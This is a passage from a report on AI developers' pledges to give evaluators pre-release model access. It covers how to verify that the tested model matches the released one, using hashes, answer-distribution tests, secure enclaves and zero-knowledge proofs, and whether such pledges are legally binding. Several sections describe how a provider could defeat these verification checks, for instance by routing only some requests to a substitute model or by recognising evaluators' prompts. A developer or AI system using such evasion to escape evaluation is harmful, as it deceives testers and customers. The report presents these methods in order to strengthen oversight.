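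The company did so on 11 November 2024, just inside the deadline. The code was open to everyone for non-commercial use, so anyone could check that part of the promise in seconds. The weights were available only to academics who requested them and whom Google DeepMind approved. This was consistent with a promise of "academic use", but it made half of the release more like an access programme, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many requests the company refuses. Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had already built similar systems by then, so the delay had harmed the field less than the protesters feared.

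Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, has a more mixed record with its Grok models:

| Model | What Musk said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 11 March 2024: within a week | Released on 17 March 2024 |
| Grok 2 | February 2025: once Grok 3 was mature, probably in a few months | Released in August 2025 |
| Grok 3 | August 2025: in about six months | No release found by early December 2026 |

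The second promise, which Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals* reported at the launch of Grok 3, was too vague to break. "A few months" might reasonably mean three or six, and only the company could say when Grok 3 was mature. The third promise had an approximate deadline of February 2026, since Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China* reported that xAI would open Grok 3 within six months. That month, Musk answered "Yes" when someone on X asked whether Grok 3 would become openly available. This only repeated his pledge, although TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) wrote that it fulfilled it.

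By the summer, Reddit users were complaining about the missed date, according to Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. As of early December, the company's known public repositories include Grok-1 and Grok 2 but not Grok 3. Musk's use of the word "about" allowed for some delay, but hardly for nine months. The company can publish code quickly when it chooses to. In July 2026 it released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, two days after a researcher reported that the tool was uploading users' files.

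Even when a company releases a model on time, people may disagree about whether it released what it promised. Musk described Grok 2 as open source, but The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* notes that the licence restricts commercial use and forbids using the model to train other large models. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry records that xAI provided the final weights but no training code. Researchers can therefore probe the finished model but cannot find out how xAI built it.

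Grok 2 was a year out of date when xAI released its weights. Models are often outdated by the time a company that sells access to them gives them away, so the promises that are easiest to check tend to cover older models, which least need outside scrutiny.

### Facebook's flawed dataset

A successful download proves that a company released something, but not that the contents are correct. Facebook's release of data to social scientists is the closest precedent, because the company gave them the access it had promised and still misled them.

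In April 2018, soon after the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, Facebook agreed to share data with academics studying its effect on elections and democracy. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to run the programme. The arrangement met several of the conditions that AI researchers now ask for. Outside academics helped choose the research projects, charitable foundations paid for them, and Facebook had no right to approve the findings before publication.

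Facebook took nearly two years to deliver the main dataset, mostly because of concerns about privacy. The version it released in February 2020 covered about 38 million web links that people had shared on the platform. For each link, the dataset gave estimates of how many users had seen, clicked on or shared it, broken down by age, sex and country and, for Americans, by political leaning. Facebook added random noise to the figures so that nobody could identify individuals.

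In September 2021 Facebook told researchers, who had by then spent a year and a half working with its data, that the American figures were wrong. It had left out users whose political leaning it could not work out, roughly half of its users in the United States. These users were probably less interested in politics than the rest, so any study of how Americans in general came across political news or misinformation could have been badly skewed. Facebook apologised and said it had made a technical error.

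Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino in Italy, found the problem by comparing the dataset with a report that Facebook had published in August 2021 on the most widely viewed content in the United States. The figures did not match, and he alerted the company.

He could not have found the error by studying the dataset alone, because nothing in it showed that people were missing. The noise may also have made odd results easier to dismiss. He needed a second measurement of the same thing, and he had one only because Facebook had published it for an unrelated purpose. A count of the American users in the dataset would probably have exposed the gap on the first day, since anyone could have compared it with the size of Facebook's audience.

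Anyone checking only whether Facebook had delivered the data would have recorded the promise as kept, though late. Legal duties to share data, such as those EU law now places on large platforms, have the same weakness unless someone also checks the data itself. Researchers who use AI models on free credits have some protection, because they can compare their results with those of paying customers. Evaluators who test a model before its release have no customers to compare results with, and can repeat their tests on the public version only after launch.

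## Checking that the model tested is the model released

A company can give an evaluator every day of access it promised and then release a different model. The evaluator may have tested an earlier version, or one with different instructions, filters or settings from those in the version customers get. In 2025, OpenAI said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to its final models, but outsiders had no way to check this.

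The model tested may differ from the model released for ordinary reasons. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that commercial models almost always go through safety training and other adjustments before release. So a model that an evaluator receives a month early will rarely be identical to the released version. But companies also have a reason to swap versions, because the one that does best in a safety test may not be the one that sells best. A late change is misleading if the company lets people believe that the test results apply to the released version.

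### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

The best-known public example involves LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 there. The programmer Willison reproduced the announcement in *llama 4*. Meta had tuned the experimental version to appeal to human voters, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

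LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd after LMArena added it, according to a post on X quoted in TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

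Meta had partly disclosed the difference. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But visitors were not told that the results did not apply to the model they could download. According to Willison (2025), LMArena changed its policy and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised.

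A company can also test many versions and publicise the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists at least 18 private versions on LMArena that it attributes to Meta because they gave answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta". A company could also submit several versions for safety tests and cite the best result.

Outsiders could compare the two versions of Maverick because Meta had released one for download. They need other methods for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

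### Hashing the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash (64 characters in the common SHA-256 format). Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A company could publish the hash of a model's weights when testing starts and again at release, without revealing the weights. Cryptographers call the first hash a commitment, because the company cannot later switch to another file without the hashes differing.

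If the two hashes match, the company calculated them from identical files. But an evaluator who uses the model through the company's servers never sees the file, so the company could publish the hash of one set of weights and run another. The published hash is still useful, because an auditor or court that later obtained the files could prove the deception. With an open model, anyone can hash the released file, so if Meta had published a hash of its LMArena entry, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have found the mismatch on launch day.

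Bucknall and colleagues suggest that, as a simpler first step, the company give each version of the model an arbitrary identification number. The numbers would reveal nothing about the model, but outsiders would have to trust the company to assign them honestly.

A company can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by using a system prompt (standing instructions added to every conversation), filters, or tools such as web search. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recall three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Hashing the weights would not have caught these changes. A company can publish separate hashes for the weights, system prompt, filters and software, so that outsiders can see which of them changed.

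If the hashes don't match, the evaluator can't tell from them whether the change matters. The hash changes completely whether the company has retrained the model for a month or only stored its weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantization). The company would have to explain the difference, and the evaluator would normally have to trust that explanation.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how the company could prove that it carried out a declared round of extra training. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone performed a computation correctly without revealing the secret data. In the less computationally demanding of two settings, each training step took about 17 seconds to prove. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours, though a laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. To limit the computation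 needed, the method covers only training that changes a small set of added weights.

### Comparing the answers

An evaluator can also compare the released model's answers with those it collected during testing. The answers may differ even if the model is the same, because models choose their words partly at random. Even without that randomness, small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change an answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and gave 80 different answers.

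Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare two collections of answers to the same prompts. One comes from a reference model, *P*, and the other from the service under examination, *Q*. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token, and call this number *k*. They then calculate a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

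MMD = (average *k* within *P*) + (average *k* within *Q*) − 2 × (average *k* between *P* and *Q*)

Suppose two answers from the same model agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different models agree at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both collections came from the same model, the result would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the evaluator mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If no more than 5% of the random splits give a result of 6 or more, the evaluator concludes that the models differ.

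With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been quantized or given a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text as AI-written. It picked up fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, but was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the providers whose services all passed, as the paper discloses.

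This method suits access promises because the evaluator does not need the weights. It can use the answers it collected from the model before release as the reference.

Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, since models differ in which options they pick most often. They used five such prompts, 50 times each, to test 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they studied in most detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents. But it also raised false alarms when only the model's instructions had changed. Comparing answers can therefore detect a new system prompt, which a hash of the weights would miss, but it cannot show whether the prompt or the model has changed.

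Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where two first words of a model's reply are almost equally likely. With the randomness turned down, even a tiny change in the weights can change which word the model produces. Their test could distinguish a model from the same model after one extra training step fairly well, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed that one of these occurred when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

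Changes after launch seem to be common, so a check on release day is not enough. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the token probabilities of 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 11 of the 24 models tested from three unofficial resellers failed an identity check. Resellers can make money by substituting a cheaper model, so this is weak evidence about what developers do. The failures are still a problem for research, because 187 academic papers had used such services.

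A determined company could evade these tests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a provider that sent only 20% of requests to a quantized copy, and the test by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. A provider that recognised the evaluator's prompts could also send only those prompts to the correct model.

### Keeping the tests and the model secret

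Evaluators therefore need to keep their prompts secret, but they usually have to send them to the company's own servers. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to protect. The evaluator may need details of the model's design, and the company may want to monitor the tests to check that the evaluator follows the agreed rules.

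They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised official tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and reduced pollution only during those tests. An AI company would not need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluator is testing its model and controls the system throughout. Google DeepMind says it does not log evaluators' inputs, but evaluators have no obvious way to confirm this.

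Companies' one good argument for seeing the tests is that they know their models best. After an early evaluation by ARC, METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that companies could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access or information. The evaluator might waste some time rediscovering what the company already knew, but would remain more independent.

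One solution is a neutral intermediary that both sides trust, which could also check the model's identity much more precisely. Karvonen and colleagues use the seed, the starting number for a computer's random choices. Someone who has the weights and the seed can recalculate an answer and should get the same token more than 98% of the time. Within 300 tokens, this method detected almost perfectly whether the weights had been reduced to four bits. However, it is difficult to find an intermediary that a company would trust with its weights.

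### Secure hardware and mathematical proofs

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected area of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside it. The hardware can compute a hash of the software and weights loaded there and sign it with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. This signed statement, called an attestation, fixes the main weakness of a published hash by linking it to the computer that produces the answers.

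This protection slows a model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 processor with and without it. With the protection, the wait for the first token rose by 9% to 16%. Total output fell by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service operates. A bigger obstacle is that companies have to adopt the system, publish the hashes and use software that outsiders can inspect. Outsiders also have to trust the chip manufacturer, and the company still physically controls the machines.

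Enclaves can also protect both sides' secrets. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer loads its model into an enclave, and the evaluator loads its test program and questions. The enclave runs the test, and a public registry records the signed result. The prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. The method suits fixed sets of questions better than red-teaming, in which people decide what to try next after reading each answer.

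A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders check a computation without trusting the hardware. The company commits to its weights and then proves that running them on a particular input produced a particular answer. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), anyone can check such a proof within seconds, but producing it takes a lot of computation.

The time needed to produce a proof has fallen quickly. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which proving a single prediction by a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes. *Sable*, published in November 2026, reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for a language model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a text of 2,000 tokens would take roughly 30 to 50 seconds. zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 13 minutes for a model less than half the size. (Karvonen and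 colleagues repeat an estimate of 18 days for zkLLM, but that estimate assumes a separate proof for every token.) Part of the improvement comes from a faster processor, and Sable does not yet keep the weights secret.

A rival system, FlashProve, does keep them secret and runs at a similar speed, although its figures are for texts of only 1,024 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a version for commercial services in which the company commits to the weights when it publishes the model.

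Half a minute of computing per answer is still too much for a service with millions of users, but it is practical for spot checks. An evaluator could collect ordinary answers and choose afterwards which ones the company must prove, so the company could not prepare for the check. Companies can also save time by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers, and handled a model with 70 billion parameters in a single run. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, but each proof reveals some of the weights.

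### One model from testing to release

In this invented example, AISI starts testing a model on 1 March 2027. It receives a hash of the weights and collects answers to a private set of harmless prompts. On 15 March the company trains the model for another day so that it refuses fewer innocent questions. It releases this version on 5 April with a new system prompt. In May it saves money by moving customers to a copy with four-bit weights, and in June it starts sending one request in five to a smaller model.

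| Change | Hash of the weights | Comparison of answers | Attestation or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training in March | Catches it if the company hashes the real release file | Probably catches it, but does not show the cause | Catches it |
| New system prompt in April | Misses it | Often catches it, but it may look like a new model | Catches it only if the company committed to the prompt |
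| Four-bit copy in May | Misses it if the company hashes only the original file | Usually catches it | Catches it |
| Smaller model for some requests in June | Misses it | Catches it with enough answers, unless the company recognises the prompts | Catches it if AISI can demand evidence for answers chosen at random |

The change in March is ordinary, and the company can handle it honestly by sending AISI the new version and delaying the launch, or by releasing on time and stating that AISI tested an earlier version. The change in June is harder to excuse, because customers would not know which model had answered them. AISI might be able to measure how often the company substituted another model. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, 500 answers to each of five prompts were enough to estimate the share of substituted requests with a typical error of less than two percentage points, provided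 that the provider chose at random which requests to substitute.

None of these checks would help if the company had never given AISI the model, because AISI would have no hash from the testing period, no earlier answers to compare and no attestation. Testers could publish the hash of every version they examined, so anyone could see whether a newly released model was on the list. But if a model was missing, the list would not show whether the company had refused access or the tester had chosen not to evaluate it, as OpenAI says METR did with GPT-5.5.

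## From public pledge to binding agreement

Even if AISI proved that a company had withheld a model, it might only be able to complain. To do more, it would need a binding term, a duty that an identified party can have a court or regulator enforce. That party would also need a remedy, something it can obtain after a breach, such as an order, damages or a fine. Few access promises provide either, and readers can't reliably tell which ones do from a document's title.

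### What makes a term binding

A court can enforce a duty only if it is definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken it. A promise of access "as appropriate" would probably fail on this point alone.

The company must also have intended to bind itself. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (English Court of Appeal, 1989), a mining group had refused to guarantee a bank's loan to its subsidiary. It wrote instead that its policy was to ensure that the subsidiary could always pay. When the subsidiary collapsed, the bank sued the group and lost, because the group had only described its policy at the time and had not promised to keep it. AI companies often use similar language. As Wang and colleagues note, the White House commitments of 2023 set out what the companies "intend" to do.

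Parties can also state that their agreement is not legally binding. In 1913 British manufacturers of carbon paper and their New York distributor wrote that their arrangement was not a legal agreement and that the courts should have no jurisdiction over it. When they fell out, the House of Lords upheld that clause in *Rose and Frank v Crompton*, but held that the individual orders the manufacturers had accepted were binding contracts. Similarly, a company and AISI could sign a non-binding memorandum about their general relationship and a binding contract for a particular test.

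English and American courts also usually require consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange. A public promise can meet this requirement. In 1892 the Court of Appeal ordered the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company to pay Louisa Carlill £100, because it had advertised a reward of that amount for anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza. Carlill had met the advertisement's conditions, and the company had shown it was serious by announcing that it had deposited £1,000 at a bank. AI companies don't ask anyone to do anything in return for their public pledges.

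A private agreement can easily include an exchange, since a tester can promise its expertise and a copy of its findings in return. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes CAISI and AISI as having national security expertise that companies lack, so their help has value to companies. Under English law, a company can also sign a deed, a formal document that makes even a one-sided promise enforceable.

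A contract that meets all these conditions can still be of little use if no one has the right to enforce it, if a court cannot grant a worthwhile remedy, or if the company is free to withdraw as soon as the duty becomes inconvenient.

### What the real documents require

The UK's memorandum with OpenAI is "voluntary, not legally binding", so the parties did not intend it to create legal obligations. It is also "without prejudice to any binding agreements", according to the same sentence of the UK government text. OpenAI and the government could therefore have a separate contract that imposes duties, but neither has published one.

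The American testing framework operates under Executive Order 14409, which also imposes no duties on companies. Section 3(c) prevents officials from using the order to create a compulsory licence. Under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government "or any other person". A hospital that suffered a cyberattack could not use the order to sue a company that had skipped the tests. President Trump can hold his own officials to the order, but it gives him no power over a company that declines to join.

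The White House text requires the framework to protect companies' confidential information and intellectual property. A company that joins would probably want those protections in a contract. That contract might bind the government to keep the model secret without binding the company to supply it.

A promise can also be precise without being binding. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump on safety controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The original text had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to hire an external auditor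 by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. By the January date it should also "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee.

These dates make the accord much easier to check. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, it has missed its deadline. But nobody can sue over the delay, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on time and then give it nothing to examine for a year.

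Members of the research consortium that NIST set up in 2023 to work on AI safety sign a contract, but it requires very little of them. It is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a type of contract that Congress created in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could work with outsiders. The consortium's version requires only "reasonable efforts" from the parties, and either side can leave on 30 days' notice. A company that tried to contribute and stopped for a plausible business reason would probably have complied.

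The consortium does, however, illustrate one advantage of a contract, which is that one party normally needs the other's consent to change it. When NIST relaunched the consortium, it told existing members that they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. A company can rewrite its public pledge at any time without anyone else's consent, and some have weakened their safety frameworks this way.

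A short notice period could let a company avoid testing. The consortium's exit clause requires twenty business days' notice, or about four weeks. Suppose a company had signed a contract with the same clause, promising AISI four weeks with every new model. It could give notice a month before a launch, wait for the contract to end and release the model untested the next day. To prevent this, the contract could continue to cover any model whose training began while it was in force.

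### What is known about CAISI's agreements

CAISI's agreements with developers are probably the most important access promises in the world, because five of the leading American developers have them. No full text of any of these agreements appears to be public, and descriptions of their legal form differ:

| Source | Description |
|---|---|
| NIST, August 2024 | "Agreements", and also a "Memorandum of Understanding" with each company |
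| Jackson, August 2024 | "Non-legally binding agreements" |
| NIST, May 2026 | "Agreements", with no legal form named |
| A spokesperson quoted by Axios, May 2026 | Partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI that reflect "updated MOUs" |
| The Next Web, May 2026 | "Not contracts", and open to withdrawal at any time |

NIST used both terms in the same announcement, so its use of "agreements" in May 2026 does not show that the newer documents are stronger. Jackson seems to have assumed that a memorandum of understanding never has legal force, which is usually but not always true. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* is the most definite, but it cites neither a text nor an official for the claim. A right to withdraw at any time would not settle whether the documents are binding either, because many contracts include that right and still bind the parties until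 one of them withdraws.

NIST does sign formal agreements, and it usually names the type when it does. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with a non-profit that builds software for secure computation. Another NIST programme, ARIA, tests models that companies submit and has a published standard agreement. The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* names the statutes that give NIST authority to sign, and specifies that NIST will not use the programme for "oversight" or certification. A company could therefore formally agree to supply its model for tests that play no part in regulating it.

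Developers' promises in their agreements with CAISI to give it access to their models are therefore probably not binding, although other parts of the agreements, such as those on confidentiality, may be. Only the agreements' texts could confirm this. NIST wrote in May 2026 that it had drafted the agreements for "flexibility", which could describe a loose contract or no contract.

The separate testing framework under the executive order is just as hard to examine. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

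### Why the public could rarely sue

American courts sometimes enforce a promise even without a contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The person suing must show that the company made a promise it should have expected people to act on, that they acted on it and lost something as a result, and that only enforcement can avoid an injustice. In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores*, a 1965 Wisconsin case, a supermarket chain told a baker that $18,000 would be enough to get him a franchise. He sold his bakery and moved his family, and the chain then raised the price. The court let him recover what he had lost by relying on the chain, but not the profits he might have made from the supermarket.

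A member of the public would struggle to make such a claim against an AI company. Few people act on a company's promise to let experts test its next model. A customer might say that she bought a subscription because of the pledge, but her loss would be only the subscription price, and she would still have to show that the pledge was a promise and not a statement of policy.

A researcher whom the company turned away usually could not enforce the pledge either. Anthropic reserves the right to reject anyone from its programme for outside researchers for any reason, so a rejected applicant has no promise to rely on. But a company might give a professor a firm written promise that she will have a version without safeguards from 1 March, and she might hire an assistant for $60,000 to work on it. If the company then changed its mind, she might recover the assistant's wages, but she probably could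 not force the company to provide the model.

AISI would have an even weaker claim, because it could hardly argue that it had reasonably relied on a memorandum that both sides had declared non-binding. Estoppel is also narrower in English law, where a party can usually use it to defend against a claim but not to bring one.

Someone who is not a party to a contract can also sometimes enforce it, as a third-party beneficiary, if the parties made it for that person's benefit. A binding contract between a company and the government to submit the company's models for testing would benefit the public, but that alone would not give members of the public a right to enforce it. American courts ask whether the parties meant to give them that right, and are especially reluctant to find that intent in contracts with governments.

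In *Moch v. Rensselaer Water Company*, decided in New York in 1928, a water company had a contract with a city to supply its fire hydrants. The company failed to provide enough pressure during a fire, and a warehouse burned down. The warehouse's owner sued and lost. The court worried that if one resident could sue, the company would be liable to everyone in the city, which was far more than it had agreed to. An AI company could make the same argument about a contract to have its models tested, particularly if a cyberattack had harmed thousands of businesses.

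In England, a 1999 act lets an outsider enforce a term of a contract if the contract expressly permits it, or if the term is meant to benefit the outsider and nothing shows that the parties did not intend the outsider to enforce it. Companies routinely exclude the act in their contracts, but they can also use it to give outsiders rights. If a contract between a company and AISI stated that a named university could enforce its right to test the model, the university would not need to sign the contract or persuade a judge that it was an intended beneficiary.

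### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

When a company needs something from a government, the government can sometimes turn the company's stated intentions into written undertakings. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its board's safety and security committee would have the authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. The arrangement was voluntary, and OpenAI could have dropped it at any time.

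OpenAI then wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A non-profit controlled the business, and state attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI therefore needed to avoid opposition from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters. On 28 October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, announced a memorandum of understanding with the company.

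In return, OpenAI accepted written conditions. The non-profit would keep control of the new corporation. The safety committee would belong to the non-profit and could require safety measures, including halting a model's release. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors would have to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also agreed to give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

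California's document has the same title as the UK's non-binding memoranda, but in this case OpenAI received something it badly needed, and each attorney general already had the power to take a charity to court. No court appears to have tested the undertakings, and some would be hard to enforce. For example, a judge might struggle to establish which interests a director had in mind when approving a launch. But OpenAI could no longer abandon the committee's powers by changing a page on its website.

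These undertakings give outside evaluators no access, and outsiders can't easily see whether the committee uses its powers. But a government could use the same kind of bargain to secure testing. If a company wanted a large public contract or help with a data centre, for example, officials could ask in return for 20 business days to test each new model. The UK's memorandum with OpenAI contains no such trade, and it expressly leaves future purchasing decisions open.

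### One missed test under four kinds of promise

In this invented example, a company promises AISI 20 business days with every new model before release, but on Tuesday 1 June 2027 it launches a model AISI has never seen. The promise is equally precise in each case, and English law governs any contract.

| Form of the promise | Who could sue over the missed test | What they could probably get |
|---|---|---|
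| Public pledge | Nobody | Nothing from a court; AISI could complain publicly |
| Non-binding memorandum | Nobody | Nothing from a court; ministers could raise it with the company |
| Contract | The British government | Wasted costs, or an order stopping the launch if it acted in time |
| Contract with fixed damages | The British government | The agreed sum, without proof of loss |

(A regulator or an investor might bring a claim for deception under any of the four, but that would depend on other laws and on what the company had told the public.)

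The government's best chance under the ordinary contract would come before the launch. If AISI learned in May that the company was about to release the model, it could ask a judge for an injunction forbidding the launch until the tests were complete. By 2 June, a judge might order the company to hand over the model, but it would be too late to test it before release.

The government could still claim damages, but these normally compensate the person suing for a loss. If AISI had spent £300,000 on specialists and computers for the test, it might recover that. It could not claim for the risk to the public, because that was not its own financial loss. For a large company, £300,000 would be a trivial price for launching a month early.

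Fixed damages, also called liquidated damages, avoid this problem. Suppose the contract set them at £2 million for each missing business day. The company would owe £40 million for 20 missing days, and the government would only have to prove the dates. That might still be too little. If launching four weeks early earned the company an extra £5 million per calendar day, it would gain £140 million and keep £100 million after paying the damages. The fixed sum would have to exceed £7 million per missing business day to make the breach unprofitable.

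Courts do not enforce a fixed sum that they consider a penalty. English judges now ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park, even though the operator had not lost £85. The government could argue that its interest in detecting a dangerous model is much stronger than the operator's interest in managing a car park. It might find it harder to succeed in an American court, which would usually ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the loss.

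### The case for soft agreements

One reason governments don't insist on contracts, despite these advantages, is that they have little power to do so. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that existing law probably does not allow the US president to force developers to submit their models. They propose a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before release. Developers would have a reason to agree, because skipping the tests would be embarrassing if criminals then used the model for cyberattacks. A short, predictable test would also be better for them than a compulsory regime.

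Soft agreements are also quicker to make and change. Lawyers negotiating a contract have to consider everything that could go wrong, and may advise a company to promise as little as possible. A company that is not legally liable for missing a day of testing may be more willing to share an unfinished model or let its engineers talk freely to the testers. Companies have fixed faults after government testing, which shows that this kind of cooperation can work.

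The failure of a planned deal between OpenAI and Anthropic may be further evidence. The two companies tested some of each other's public models in 2025. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they later came close to a new agreement to test each other's systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says the deal fell through after reaching the contracts stage. Formal terms may have put them off, but rivals have many other reasons not to show each other their unreleased products.

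Voluntary arrangements can also become harder to refuse over time. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that the American framework could become an expected standard of care if most developers joined it. A company that skipped the tests might then find it harder to convince a court, after an accident, that it had behaved reasonably. This is plausible, but it would help only after someone had been harmed. It also depends on outsiders knowing the usual practice, which they do not because the framework is unpublished.

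The main weakness of a soft agreement is that it offers the least protection when a company or another government has a strong reason to ignore it. AISI's access worked fairly well until autumn 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models. The companies had no binding duty to AISI to cite in reply. With a contract, they could have told the White House that complying would put them in breach and cost them money. A request would probably not have excused the breach, but a legal order, such as the export restrictions of June 2026, probably would have. The White House could then have issued such an order, but it would have needed legal authority and might have had to defend the order in court.

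A contract can also preserve much of the flexibility that companies value. The parties could make only a few terms binding, such as the number of days, the version supplied and the duty to explain a delay, and leave joint research and informal advice to a separate memorandum. They could allow a few shorter tests each year for urgent releases and renegotiate the technical details every six months. A company would still take on some legal risk, but only for a few duties, and it could easily tell if it was about to break one.

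## Suing or fining a company over a broken public promise

A company that publicly promises early testing of its models usually has no legal duty to anyone to provide it. But the promise is also a statement about how the company behaves, and regulators and courts can punish some misleading statements even without a contract. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* pointed out in July 2023 that the White House commitments had no enforcement mechanism, but that a company that made them publicly and then ignored them could face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. Investors who bought shares in the company might also have a claim.

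### When a broken promise is a deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, the agency has to show that a company said or omitted something in a way likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that the point was material, meaning likely to affect what customers chose to buy or use. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

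A broken promise does not always meet this test. A company may sincerely plan to have its next model tested and later change its mind, in which case its original statement was true when it made it. Deception is easier to prove if the company describes what it does now or has already done, as these invented statements show:

| What the company tells customers | What would make it false | What would prove it |
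|---|---|---|
| "We intend to give AISI early access to new models" | The company had no such intention | Internal emails from the time |
| "AISI tests all our new models before release" | A model went on sale untested and the company left the statement up | The release date and AISI's confirmation |
| "AISI had this model for 20 business days before release" | AISI had it for 18 | Access records |

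A company's account of how it has kept its pledges may therefore expose it to more legal risk than the pledges themselves. Anthropic has a page, last updated on 23 July 2026, about how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. A claim to be meeting a commitment can already be false when the company makes it, and is much easier to disprove than a claim to be working towards one.

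### How the FTC enforced voluntary privacy promises

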